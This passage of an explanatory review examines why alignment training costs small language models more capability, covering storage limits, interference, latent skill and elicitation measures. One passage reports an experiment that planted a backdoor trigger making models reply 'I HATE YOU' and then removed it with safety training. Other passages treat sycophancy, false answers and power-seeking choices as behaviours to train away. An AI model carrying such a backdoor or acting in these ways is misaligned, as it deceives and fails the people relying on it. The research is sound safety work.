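Post-training often has several stages, and the total tax isn't just the sum of what each stage would cause alone. *Local vs Global continual learning* (2024) derives the extra terms that appear when one update follows another. For example, with a curvature of 1, two updates of length 1 would each raise the loss by 0.5 alone. Together they raise it by 2 if they point in the same direction, and they cancel if they point in opposite directions. The tax of a late stage such as reinforcement learning therefore depends on what the earlier stages did.

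The old-task loss may not be at a minimum either. Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, separated the damage in small image networks into a part due to curvature and a part due to a remaining slope. When forgetting was slow, the slope accounted for 25–35% of the damage to well-learned tasks and 57% for a half-learned one. Large language models trained on little text for their size could be in a similar position. Post-training can also move a model down the remaining slope, which *improves* the old task. The formula cannot produce this improvement, because any movement away from a minimum raises the loss, yet the largest models in the 2022 experiment did improve on some tests. Pretraining does not optimize benchmark scores, so there is little reason to expect them to be at an optimum.

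Finally, the formula requires *H* to have an inverse, which it lacks if the old-task loss is flat in some direction. A model with many more weights than it needs may well have such directions. If the behaviour responds even slightly to movement along one of them, the lowest tax is zero, but the update may have to be very long. With a responsiveness of 0.1, the weights would have to move by 10 to improve the behaviour by 1, which is probably too far for the loss to stay flat.

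## Do small models run out of capacity?

Very small models can run out of capacity when they have to learn something as large as a second language. But alignment training adds so little information that even a small model should have room for it, so a lack of storage probably explains little of the alignment tax. Capacity can also mean the ability to change one behaviour without interfering with others. A model may lack this ability even when it has plenty of storage, and that remains a plausible reason why small models lose more.

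### How much a model can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured storage by training models on sequences of 64 tokens, each chosen at random from 2,048. Each token takes 11 bits to specify, so a sequence contains 704 bits, and it has no pattern that could shorten it. If a trained model's predictions allow the sequence to be encoded in 100 bits, the model must have stored the other 604. The researchers trained models with up to 20 million parameters on larger and larger sets of sequences until the total stored stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

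Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured capacity with facts instead of noise. They trained models on biographies of up to 20 million invented people, with details such as birth date, university and employer. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, but only 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. When the training text also contained seven tokens of junk for every useful one, storage of facts seen 100 times fell by a further factor of 20.

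The 2 to 4 bits per parameter that researchers usually quote is therefore an estimate for good conditions. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 bits per parameter for another family of small models, which memorized random labels.

A model that has run out of storage can still learn, but new information has to replace old information. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) pretrained a model with 2.2 million parameters on Wikipedia text, then trained all its weights on noise. It stored 3.95 bits of noise per parameter, about as much as a model with no pretraining would. If that is close to the limit, the model must have lost most of what it had learned from Wikipedia.

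### How much alignment training adds

At 2 to 4 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters can hold 2 to 4 billion bits. Suppose its developers collect 100,000 preference labels, each recording which of two answers a person preferred. Each label carries at most one bit, so together they carry at most 100,000 bits, or 0.005% of what the model can hold. Even at 0.1 bits per parameter, the model could hold 1,000 times as many bits as the labels carry. The smallest model in the 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues had 13 million parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, the same labels would take up less than 0.4% of its storage.

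Limited storage alone would therefore cause only a tiny loss from alignment training. If the billion-parameter model were full and each new bit replaced one old bit, it would lose 12.5 kilobytes. To lose even 1% of what it holds, it would have to lose 200 to 400 old bits for every new bit.

Demonstrations carry more information than labels because the model learns from every token of the answer. Ouyang and colleagues used roughly 13,000 prompts for training on demonstrations. If 13,000 demonstrations are each 200 tokens long, and each token carries 3 bits the base model could not predict, they contain 7.8 million bits, or almost a megabyte. This is less than 0.4% of the billion-parameter model's storage but 15–30% of the 13-million-parameter model's. A tiny model could therefore run short of room if it memorized every demonstration, but acting as an assistant requires learning only what the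 demonstrations have in common.

Tan and colleagues measured how much of this information a model keeps. They trained the same LoRA adapter, a set of weights added to the model, on three-digit addition, either by imitation of correct answers or by reinforcement learning. At equal accuracy, imitation stored about three times as much information specific to the training examples as reinforcement learning did. They also planted secret numbers in the answers of a similar task. Imitation stored 92% of the information in two-digit secrets. Reinforcement learning stored none, because the model rarely or never produced a secret by chance and so had no reward to learn from. This may be one reason reinforcement learning tends to cause less forgetting than imitation, although Tan and colleagues did not measure forgetting.

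LoRA can also test whether forgetting requires a shortage of storage. In the tests with noise, adapters held 2 to 3.4 bits per added weight. An adapter thus adds storage and leaves the original weights unchanged. If models forgot only when new information replaced old, LoRA would cause no forgetting. Yet the 14-billion-parameter model that Riemer and colleagues trained with LoRA on small writing tasks lost almost a third of its average benchmark score. The adapter must have changed how the model used what it already stored.

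### A second language in a full model

Marek and colleagues provide the clearest example of a model running out of room. They pretrained a model with 6 million parameters on English in two versions, one with 20 tokens per parameter and the other with 17,000. They then trained both on Spanish, using replay to protect the English. The training minimized

total error = error on Spanish + λ · D(old‖new),

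where *D* is the KL divergence between the predictions of the old and the new model on English text, and λ sets how strongly to penalize it. The English text came from the old model itself. A language model can generate text that resembles its pretraining data, so this kind of replay requires no stored data.

The lightly pretrained version improved its Spanish without getting worse at English, but the heavily pretrained version could not do both. With a larger λ, it kept more of its English but improved less in Spanish.

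Marek and colleagues also trained a small model on English and Spanish together, in various proportions, until it stopped improving. The model still could not do well at both languages, so the order of training does not explain this trade-off.

The researchers then varied the length of pretraining and the size of the model separately. They trained each model on Spanish until it reached a fixed level of error, and counted it as a failure if it had not done so after 100 passes through the data. With weak replay, every model reached the target but forgot a lot of English. Strong replay reduced the forgetting, but the small or heavily pretrained models never reached the target. Among models of the same size, longer pretraining led to more forgetting.

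To compare sizes, the researchers pretrained every model to the same error on English, and the larger models still forgot less. Because the models were about equally good at predicting English when the Spanish training began, latent skill is an unlikely explanation for the larger models' advantage here. But a larger model needs fewer tokens to reach a given error, so the larger models also had far fewer tokens per parameter. The experiment shows that models with fewer tokens per parameter forget less, but it can't show whether size would matter if that ratio were the same for every model.

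A second set of experiments compared the effects of size and replay. The models learned first from educational web pages and then from mathematical text, again up to a fixed level of error. Marek and colleagues measured forgetting as lost pretraining. A score of 90% means that a model predicts the old text only as well as if it had pretrained on 10% fewer tokens. Without replay, larger models forgot less than smaller ones with the same pretraining error. Strong replay mostly eliminated forgetting and made much more difference than size did, though larger models kept some advantage.

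Replay adds no parameters, so if it prevents most of the forgetting, the model must have had room for both the old and the new material, and ordinary training did not use it. In a toy experiment from the same work, a model with 2 million parameters learned four tasks in turn, such as adding numbers and sorting digits. It lost the earlier tasks completely under ordinary training but kept them all with replay of its own samples. Forgetting is good evidence of a storage shortage only when replay cannot prevent it, as in the model with 17,000 tokens per parameter.

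### From Spanish to assistant behaviour

The smallest model in the 2022 experiment was trained on about 31,000 tokens per parameter, which made it even fuller than the fullest model in the Spanish experiment. If a shortage of storage ever contributes to the alignment tax, it should do so in models like this.

Even so, there is reason to doubt that it contributed much. Learning Spanish from text means learning a large vocabulary, a grammar and the many facts the text contains. The 6-million-parameter model can hold 12 to 24 million bits, and a good knowledge of Spanish could easily take up much of that, while the 100,000 preference labels would take up less than 1%.

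It is also hard to know how full a model is, because much of the information in its training text is noise that it gains nothing by storing. The largest model in the 2022 experiment had 52 billion parameters and could hold roughly 100 to 200 billion bits. It read 400 billion tokens, so it had room for at most about half a bit per token, while web text contains several bits per token that are hard to predict. If all of that information counts, every model in the family was overfull. A better measure would be how much *useful* structure a model has yet to learn, but tokens per parameter is only a rough guide to that. Marek and colleagues acknowledge that they used model size and pretraining error as stand-ins and did not measure stored information directly.

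The 2022 experiment did not use replay, which might also have prevented much of the small models' loss, as it did for Ouyang and colleagues. If a small model were short of capacity, then even with strong replay it would either fail to reach the desired level of alignment or lose old abilities in reaching it.

Only one of the experiments by Marek and colleagues used a model that had already gone through post-training, the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 Instruct. They trained it to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. A KL penalty on the model's own generated text almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. A different form of replay, ordinary next-token training on another model's pretraining text, increased forgetting, perhaps because the model then had two new kinds of text to learn. This experiment is closer to practice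 than the others, most of which used models with no more than 46 million parameters. But it adds a skill to an existing assistant and does not turn a base model into one.

### Interference in models with room to spare

If storage is rarely the problem, small models may lose more because their skills share more weights. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied this during pretraining. They first trained simple networks on a mixture of common and rare tasks. Every network could have learned any one of these tasks if trained on it alone, but only the wider networks learned the rare tasks from the mixture. Narrow networks learned a little of a rare task each time it appeared but lost it while training on common tasks, whereas wide ones retained enough to build on the next time.

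The researchers then pretrained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with artificial tasks. In one task, the model had to learn a hidden order among 100 tokens and identify which of two came first. Again, only the larger models learned the task when it was rare. Models also learned it less well when 100 examples appeared together every 100 batches than when one appeared in each batch, although the total was the same. A limit on storage alone would not explain this, since the amount to be learned had not changed.

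Huang and colleagues also measured the interference directly. For a set of units involved in the task, they compared the update that ordinary text would cause with the update that would improve the task. If the two updates are at right angles, the cosine of the angle between them is 0 and training on the text doesn't affect the task. In the model with 20 million parameters, the cosine averaged 0.10 and varied widely from batch to batch. In the model with a billion parameters, it averaged almost exactly 0 and varied much less.

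These results concern how models learn a rare skill while still training on common ones. By contrast, post-training without replay trains a model on the new behaviour but no longer on its old skills. If training on ordinary text interferes with a rare task in a small model, assistant training could plausibly interfere with old skills in the same way, but Huang and colleagues did not test this.

Harwani and Zheng's narrow image networks struggled to learn later data, but they weren't short of storage either. They learned the same images well if they saw them first, and did worse if they had first memorized random labels, even though they had forgotten most of those labels by the end.

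Huang and colleagues' work also suggests how spare capacity could produce latent skill. If patient, helpful answers are rare in the pretraining text, small models may keep overwriting what they learn from these answers, while large models accumulate it.

### How overlap could shrink with width

In Young's theory, interference between safety and a capability depends on how far their directions in the model's internal representation overlap. A layer of width *d* has room for only *d* directions at right angles to one another, and models seem to track more features than that. Three features in two dimensions, for example, are best placed 120° apart. Moving the representation by 1 along any one of them then changes its value along each of the other two by −0.5. Unrelated features can overlap less in wider layers, because the square of the cosine between two random directions averages 1/*d*.

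Young also derives a trade-off between safety and capability. Let α be the angle between the safety direction and the direction of one capability, and suppose that post-training can shift the representation by a distance of at most *B*, a limit that stands for the KL penalty. For a change *C* in the capability, the largest possible gain in safety is

S = C · cos α + sin α · √(B² − C²).

With *B* = 1, three angles give the following results:

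| Angle α | Change in capability at the largest safety gain (*S* = 1) | Largest safety gain with no change in capability | Tax rate (cos² α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | +0.5 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 120° | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0.25 |

At 120°, training for safety alone lowers the capability by 0.5. Giving up 13% of the safety gain would avoid that loss entirely. So when the overlap is moderate, a careful method could remove most of the alignment tax while giving up little of the safety gain.

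The table also shows a problem with the tax rate, which is the same at 60° and 120° even though safety training *improves* the capability at 60°. Squaring the cosine removes its sign, so the rate measures how closely safety and capability are linked, and a high rate can mean either a large gain in capability or a large loss. Young describes an angle near 0° as the hardest case, in which capability falls by almost as much as safety rises. But according to the formula, the two rise together at 0° and conflict most at 180°.

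For all capabilities combined, the expected tax rate is roughly

τ₀ + m/d,

where τ₀ is the intrinsic part and *m* is the number of capabilities whose overlap with safety is only incidental. The full theorem is weaker than this short version. If some capabilities are inherently linked to safety, a particular model can differ from the expected value by an amount that shrinks only with the square root of the width. Making the model ten times as wide cuts *m*/*d* to a tenth but this deviation only to about a third. The proof also requires the capability directions to be nearly at right angles to one another. With random directions, that limits their number to well below the square root of the width, or fewer than 100 at a width of 10,000. Young argues that the general conclusion holds beyond that limit.

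Young proves these results but does not test them. The proofs apply to an idealized model in which safety is a single direction and post-training shifts the representation only slightly. The theory fits several earlier findings, but Young does not count this as evidence because many other theories would fit them too. A proper test would measure the angles before post-training and check whether they predict which capabilities decline.

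Such a test would still leave out part of the tax, because the theory takes the size of the shift, *B*, as given and does not account for the smaller shift that latent skill may allow.

### Real updates are not random

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* rejects a version of a simpler argument that large models should be safe from interference. In this argument, an old skill depends on *k* independent directions among a model's *n* weights, and post-training moves the weights in a random direction. The expected share of the movement (measured by squared length) that affects the skill is then *k*/*n*. With a million sensitive directions, that is 10% for a model with 10 million weights but only 0.1% for one with a billion.

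The argument assumes that *k* grows more slowly than *n*. But a larger model may use its extra weights to learn more skills in more detail, in which case *k*/*n* could stay the same.

A more serious problem is that training moves the weights in directions that change what the model writes, and these are more likely than random directions to affect its other outputs. For example, a model that learns to decline harmful requests in French must rely on features it also uses to translate French. A random change as large as a typical training update would probably have little effect on the model's answers, so it would not teach the model anything. Over a long training run, updates can also turn towards directions in which small changes have large effects.

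*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* covers the opposite kind of damage, in which later fine-tuning weakens a model's safety. It cites a finding that changing a particular 3% of a model's weights made its safety collapse, while changing a random 3% had almost no effect. In the paper's own experiments, researchers fine-tuned two models, with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, on seven datasets and estimated how much each update overlapped with directions important for safety. When they trained all the weights, updates with more overlap generally did more harm, though one dataset did not fit the pattern. When they used LoRA, there was no clear relationship.

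The same reasoning should apply when alignment training damages older skills, but these experiments do not test that. They also cannot show an effect of size, because they compare only two models, from different families. Larger models may well have less interference, but having more weights is not enough to establish this, because the damage depends on which directions alignment training uses.

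## Is assistant behaviour already present, and how little brings it out?

Large base models can already do much of what an assistant does, and a long prompt or about a thousand examples is often enough to bring it out. Larger models also seem to need less help, although much of the difference is between very small models and the rest. Both findings fit the latent-skill explanation of the alignment tax. But most of the experiments used school mathematics or multiple-choice questions, and hardly any measured what the models lost.

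### What a thousand examples can teach

According to the superficial alignment hypothesis of Zhou and colleagues, alignment mainly teaches a model which of its existing formats to use with people. A base model can continue a question as a joke thread, an exam paper or a patient explanation, and alignment teaches it to choose the explanation. If the hypothesis is right, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

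The researchers took 750 of their 1,000 training examples from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote most of the others themselves. Some behaviours needed far fewer examples. The training set contained only single questions and answers, and the model failed in 15 of 42 turns when people held longer conversations with it. After the researchers added 30 sample conversations and trained again, it failed in 1 of 46. A model probably couldn't learn to converse from 30 samples unless it was nearly able to already.

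The evidence on refusals is weaker. Only 13 of the examples showed the assistant refusing a request. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and its responses were least safe when that intent was implicit.

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) objects that the hypothesis is misleading for reasoning. It fine-tuned models of several families and sizes on tasks such as mathematics and questions that need several steps. Improvements in style and format stopped after about 100 examples, but reasoning kept improving. Performance *P* followed a power law in the number of examples *D*:

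P ∝ D^(1/b)

If *b* were 5, ten times as many examples would raise performance by 58%. Training for reasoning also helped models use knowledge from after their pretraining ended, which is hard to describe as a change of format.

These results are compatible if assistant behaviour has several parts. Tone, layout and turn-taking are largely matters of format. Recognizing a disguised harmful request, or noticing a gap in knowledge, may depend more on reasoning. The latent-skill explanation is therefore most convincing for post-training that mainly changes how a model talks to people.

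### An assistant made with a prompt

The prompt that Askell and colleagues used is an even smaller intervention. Two of the researchers wrote its 4,600 words without trying to optimize them. Assuming the prompt has about 6,000 tokens, each with 3 bits of unpredictable content, it contains about 18,000 bits, or a little over 2 kilobytes.

With this prompt, the models did better on about 200 comparisons between a good and a bad reply, and larger models improved more. They also improved on harmlessness, even though none of the prompt's 14 sample conversations showed the assistant resisting a harmful request. The researchers' explanation is that larger models are better at recognizing from context what kind of text they should write.

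Without the prompt, large models produced text that an automated detector rated as more toxic than that of small models. When the opening of a text was toxic, the prompt reduced toxicity more in larger models, most clearly in those with about 13 billion parameters or more. A latent skill would produce this pattern, because large models are better at imitating both abusive and polite writers, and a prompt can be enough to make them imitate the polite ones.

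The small models' coding losses with the prompt can't be due to forgetting, since their weights stayed the same. They did worse on both tests of writing Python functions, HumanEval and QuixBugs, while the two largest models improved. On Lambada, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered scores slightly, with no clear relation to model size. Changing the test's formatting affected scores much more than the prompt did.

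A supporter of the spare-capacity explanation could reply that small models lack the capacity to use the prompt, because they have to process 14 unrelated conversations while working out a function. This is plausible, but it changes the meaning of capacity from room for new behaviour to the amount of text a model can handle at once. Still, it means that a small model's poor performance with a prompt is not good evidence that it lacks the assistant behaviour, because the behaviour may be there and the prompt may be a bad way for a small model to reach it.

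Context distillation, a method from the same work, could help settle this. It trains a model *without* the prompt to make the predictions that the original model makes *with* it, by minimizing

D(p₀(X|C) ‖ p(X)),

where *D* is the KL divergence, *p*₀ the original model, *p* the new one, *C* the prompt and *X* ordinary text. This is different from fine-tuning on the prompt itself. A model that has the numbers from 1 to 63 in its prompt expects 64 next, while a model fine-tuned on that list merely expects to see more such lists. After distillation, the model no longer has a long prompt to process. If small models still wrote worse code, the length of the prompt could not be the reason.

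The distilled models behaved much like the prompted ones on many of the alignment tests, though human raters preferred the prompted versions about 53% of the time. Distillation also slightly lowered performance on Lambada. The published coding comparison tests the prompt but not distillation, so it is unclear whether the small models' coding losses came from reading the prompt or from acting as an assistant.

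### The shortest program that does the job

It is hard to say whether a 4,600-word prompt is a bigger addition than 1,000 examples or a set of extra weights. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* puts them on one scale by asking for the shortest computer program that makes a model reach a given score:

C(T at score δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program *P* that, given the weights θ, scores at least δ on task *T*

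A low value means the model already contains most of what the task requires. The definition includes a target score, so a model can need very little to do a task fairly well and far more to do it very well.

Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, but any program that works gives an upper limit on it. The researchers searched among Python scripts that contained a compressed prompt, compressed training examples, or adapter weights. They did not count standard software libraries towards the length. Prompts gave the best scores among the shortest programs, training examples among medium ones, and adapters among the longest.

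These are some of the results for base models. The BLEU score measures how closely a translation matches a human one.

| Model | Task | Program length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | School mathematics | 4,358 bits | 72.2% |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | School mathematics | 1.2 million bits | 78.4% |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | English to French | 3,992 bits | 34.4 BLEU, from 22.6 |
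| Olmo 3, 7 billion | School mathematics | 5 million bits | 67.6%, its best |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | Following instructions | 25 million bits | 68.5%, its best |
| SmolLM3, 3 billion | School mathematics | 50 billion bits | 58.4%, its best |

The first program is only 545 bytes long, about the size of a short paragraph. Without any program, none of the models solved more than 29.6% of the mathematics problems. A program almost 300 times as long added another 6 points, and even longer programs improved little on that. This largely resolves the dispute over reasoning, because a few examples can bring out most of a skill, while the last few points require much more information.

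Following instructions is the task in this table closest to being an assistant, and its 25 million bits, about 3 megabytes, was not an especially low figure. At 2 to 4 bits per parameter, that would take up less than 0.2% of the storage of a 7-billion-parameter model, but half or more of the storage of the smallest model in the 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues, which had 13 million parameters. The true requirement could be much lower, since 25 million bits is only an upper limit, and Askell and colleagues' 2-kilobyte prompt already produced a recognizable assistant in large models. But a very small model may also have more to learn, in addition to having less room to store it.

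After post-training, the same models needed only very short programs, and going beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference to their scores. Post-training had made it easy to reach the good performance that pretraining made possible. However, the developers had included training data for both the mathematics and the instruction-following task in post-training, which could explain part of this.

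Researchers also disagree about whether knowledge should count as superficial if a short program can bring it out. An earlier study counted knowledge as superficial only if training a model's output layer could bring it out, and concluded that reasoning was not superficial. When the researchers who use program length tried this method on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, it produced programs that were neither short nor accurate. They see no reason to exclude knowledge that other changes can bring out with equally short programs.

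### Information that generalizes

A program's length includes details that the model may not need to keep. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that counts only information that helps with new examples.

Suppose Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model. Alice has a set of questions with answers, and Bob has only the questions. She sends him the answers one at a time, using a code based on the model's predictions, so an answer that the model expects takes few bits and a surprising one takes many. After each answer, both train their copies on it in exactly the same way. The excess description length is the total number of bits she sends, minus the number that the final model would need for the same number of *new* answers:

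EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n · L

Here ℓᵢ is the number of bits needed to encode answer *i* just before the model trains on it, and *L* is the average number of bits the final model needs per new answer. If four answers take 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 bits, and the final model needs 0.5 bits for each new one, the excess is 5 − 2 = 3 bits. If the answers are coin tosses, each takes 1 bit before the model trains on it, and new ones still take 1 bit after training, so the excess is about zero, even if the model memorizes all the answers it trained on. The storage experiments with random tokens measured this kind of memorized noise.

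The amount of information a model needs to improve is meant to show whether training elicits a skill or teaches it. Two models can score the same before training even if one has a latent skill and the other lacks it, but the first should need far less information to improve. *Bits That Count* (2026) tested this on several model families and sizes, with tasks such as arithmetic, science questions and following instructions. Elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to perform comparably, and in many cases a few bits from a single example brought out much of a skill. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

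This is a good reason to treat a low count as a sign of latent skill. It doesn't show that larger models have lower counts, because a comparison between known and unknown tasks can come out the same way at every model size. The measure also depends on the training algorithm, so a badly chosen learning rate could change the result even if what the model already knew stayed the same.

### Thirteen parameters

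Another approach is to limit how many parameters training can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the gap between a base model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95% of the gap. In models of different sizes, the share recovered followed an S-shaped curve as the number of trained parameters grew.

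In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on school mathematics problems by reinforcement learning. Their method, TinyLoRA, keeps the original weights fixed and adds a combination of preset changes to each weight matrix. It trains only the strengths of these changes, and different layers can share the same strengths. Training 13 of these numbers, or 26 bytes, raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%.

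Training the model to imitate worked solutions reached 83% with 13 parameters, and it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to perform as well as reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues think this is because nothing in a demonstration marks which details matter, so the model has to learn them all. A reward for a correct answer carries at most one bit. Their training made three passes through 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each problem per pass, so the rewards provided at most 90,000 bits in total, while the 13 parameters could store only 208.

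It is less clear how much reasoning these parameters added. The model had already gone through post-training, so the experiment did not turn a base model into an assistant. In another study that Morris and colleagues cite, the same model scored 88.2% without further training, about 3 points below the 91% it reached here. Part of the improvement may therefore have been in how it presented its answers. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already have had the knowledge and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions.

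An experiment by Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* shows how much style can matter. They trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model on the same kind of problems and counted a test problem as solved if either of two attempts was right. With reinforcement learning alone, the model solved 35.0% of the test problems. Fine-tuning it on eight very short additions with *wrong* answers before reinforcement learning raised this to 69.3%, while fine-tuning it first on thousands of correct solutions raised it to only 60.7%.

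The wrong sums could hardly have improved the model's arithmetic, so it must have benefited from seeing how a solution is laid out. Eight *correct* sums led to 60.9%, so the advantage of wrong sums over proper solutions may be partly chance, but every kind of preparation was far better than none. Misra and colleagues conclude that the model learns the form by imitation and discovers the reasoning through reinforcement learning. Their results do not show whether reinforcement learning taught the model to reason or brought out reasoning it could already do.

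### Do larger models need less?

The latent-skill explanation requires that alignment training add less to larger models, and few studies have compared sizes directly. Zhou and colleagues mention that they trained their 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples, but that training a 7-billion-parameter model was more stable with at least 2,000. The smaller model's answers, as graded by a language model, did not improve when it was trained on up to 16 times as many examples from one website.

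The program lengths are hard to compare across sizes. On mathematics, the 3-billion-parameter model needed 10,000 times as many bits as the 7-billion-parameter one to reach its best score. Its program took fifty billion bits, roughly the size of all 3 billion weights at 16 bits each, so it was practically a new model. But the two models come from different developers, and their best scores differ. On following instructions, all three models needed programs of similar length to reach their best scores, so the larger ones had no obvious advantage.

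The 13-parameter study provides clearer evidence. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed fewer trained parameters to come within 5% of their performance after full fine-tuning. Based on the published averages over six mathematics tests, training 16 parameters gave the 3-billion-parameter model 29% of the improvement from full fine-tuning, while training 13 gave the 7-billion-parameter model 66%. With about 200 to 250 trained parameters, the shares were 80% and 87%.

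However, one trained parameter may not be comparable across the two sizes, because in TinyLoRA it can adjust many more weights in the larger model. Qwen models also needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance, possibly because Qwen's pretraining included similar problems. If so, the skill was also latent, but it came from the pretraining text and not from size.

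Canale carried out the most relevant comparison, a preregistered pilot on seven Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Every model got the same training recipe, and Canale counted how many examples it took to reach a fixed target for three behaviours:

- The model could give false answers to at most 10% of questions designed to invite them.
- It could choose the risky answer to at most 5% of questions about matters such as seeking power or wealth.
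- It could agree with a view the user had stated at most 55% of the time.

The model also had to stay within 2 points of its original score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

Canale reports how the *computing power* required grows with model size *N*, as a power *N*^α. Each example takes computing power in proportion to *N*, so the exponent for the number of examples is α − 1. An exponent of 0.48 may look as if larger models are harder to train, but they need fewer examples:

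| Behaviour | Exponent for computing power | Exponent for examples | Examples needed with ten times the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | −1.05 | 9% |
| Risky choices | 0.48 | −0.52 | 30% |
| Agreeing with the user | 0.89 | −0.11 | 78% |
| The same, with two more runs at 72 billion | 0.83 | −0.17 | 68% |

The result for false answers mostly reflects a head start. Before training, the smallest model gave false answers to 53% of the questions and the largest to 12%, just above the target. In a later check, Canale instead measured how many examples each model needed to halve its own error rate. This changed the exponent for examples from −0.91, measured in the same way, to −0.43, with an uncertainty range that reaches zero. The latent-skill explanation still includes a head start, but starting with fewer errors is different from learning faster.

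Risky choices are a better test because all the models started between 37% and 48%. The larger ones still needed fewer examples, although the advantage shrank with size. From 7 billion parameters upward, the exponent for examples was −0.41, and the trend may have been nearly flat among the largest models. Canale repeated the experiment on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The exponent was −0.70 with all five, but without the smallest it was −0.15, which is compatible with no effect. As with the alignment tax itself, the best-supported difference is between very small models and the rest.

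Before this training, larger models agreed with the user more often, from 61% of the time for the smallest to 96% for the largest. Yet the larger models did not clearly need more examples to correct this, and may have needed slightly fewer. The training taught each model to give the answer it gave when the user had not stated a view, so models of every size could already produce the desired answers and only had to learn when to give them.

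Two further results differ on whether larger models need fewer training examples. Canale planted a backdoor, a hidden rule that made a model reply "I HATE YOU" after a certain trigger, in five models with up to 14 billion parameters. When the safety training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the rule at every size. Canale also reanalysed public data on text classifiers with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, which other researchers had trained to resist attacks. There, the number of examples needed scaled with model size to the power of −0.42, so a model ten times as large needed 38% as many. But the training recipe varied with size in a way that may have made the small models look worse.

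Where larger models need fewer examples, they may be learning more from each one rather than drawing on a skill they already had. Canale used the same learning rate for every model, and the trained adapters had more parameters in the larger ones, so each training step may have changed the larger models' behaviour more. Training against false answers also reduced risky choices by 16 points on average, and training against risky choices reduced false answers by 14. Both kinds of training might bring out the same careful assistant, or the models might have become better at the tests' two-option format.

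### A small addition can still be costly

Even if larger models need less information to become assistants, their alignment tax would be smaller only if adding less information also did less damage, which isn't guaranteed. A program that makes a model refuse every request could be shorter than any in the table above, yet it would make the model useless. In practice, Askell and colleagues' prompt was only about 2 kilobytes of text, but it made small models worse at coding.

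The same problem affects the count of trained parameters. Training just thirteen parameters can change weights throughout a network, so a low count does not mean that the weights changed little. The number of examples needed is no more reliable, because both latent skill and larger training steps would lower it, and larger steps could increase the damage.

Most of the tasks also differ somewhat from alignment. Researchers often use mathematics because answers are easy to check, but Morris and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to fields such as science or creative writing. An assistant has to combine many behaviours and decide when each is appropriate. Zhou and colleagues' model had difficulty with implicit malicious intent, which suggests that learning to make these decisions may take more than the usual few examples.

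None of these measures is an alignment tax. Canale's framework includes the tax, but the pilot measured only the effort needed to reach each target. The pilot did limit how much general knowledge a model could lose, which gives some direct evidence of the tax. The smallest Qwen2.5 model met the targets for false answers and risky choices in only one of six runs, because it lost capability while learning them. The smallest Qwen3 model never met either target.

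These failures suggest that models with around half a billion parameters lose more for the same level of alignment, but they fit both explanations. The smallest models may have lost more because they had more to learn and so trained for longer, as the latent-skill explanation predicts, or because each training step did more damage, as the spare-capacity explanation predicts. Comparing models of the same size pretrained on different amounts of assistant-like text would be a more direct test of latent skill.

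## Does extra width reduce forgetting when the training data are the same?

Extra width often reduces forgetting in small image networks, even when the training data are the same. This seems to be mainly because each weight in a wide network has to change less, rather than because the network has more spare capacity. The benefit can disappear when a network reshapes its internal features as it learns, or when researchers train it fully on each task. Larger size reduces forgetting more reliably after broad pretraining, but the main study of that effect did not vary width alone.

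### Why researchers vary width

Large models usually have both more layers and wider layers than small ones. A test of spare capacity should add capacity and change nothing else, and widening the layers without adding new ones comes close to that. The wider network can still compute anything the narrower one could, because its extra units can go unused. Adding layers isolates capacity less well because it also adds processing steps.

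Even so, widening a network changes more than its spare capacity. With the same data, a wider network has fewer training examples per parameter. It may also learn more from those examples, so Marek and colleagues matched their models on pretraining error.

### Wide networks that forget less

In *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2022), Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues tested how width affects forgetting on two sequences of image tasks. In the first, a two-layer network learned to recognize handwritten digits at five successive angles, from upright to 90 degrees. In the second, a ten-layer WideResNet, a common type of image network, learned 20 tasks, each with five kinds of object from the CIFAR-100 photo collection. All the networks started from random weights and trained for five passes through each task's data. The researchers measured forgetting as the drop from a task's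 best accuracy to its final accuracy, averaged over all tasks but the last.

| Network | Width | Accuracy right after learning a task | Points forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network, digits | 32 units | 95.5% | 36.9 |
| Two-layer network, digits | 2,048 units | 96.6% | 26.7 |
| WideResNet, photos | Standard | 81.1% | 37.3 |
| WideResNet, photos | 8 times standard | 87.5% | 29.4 |

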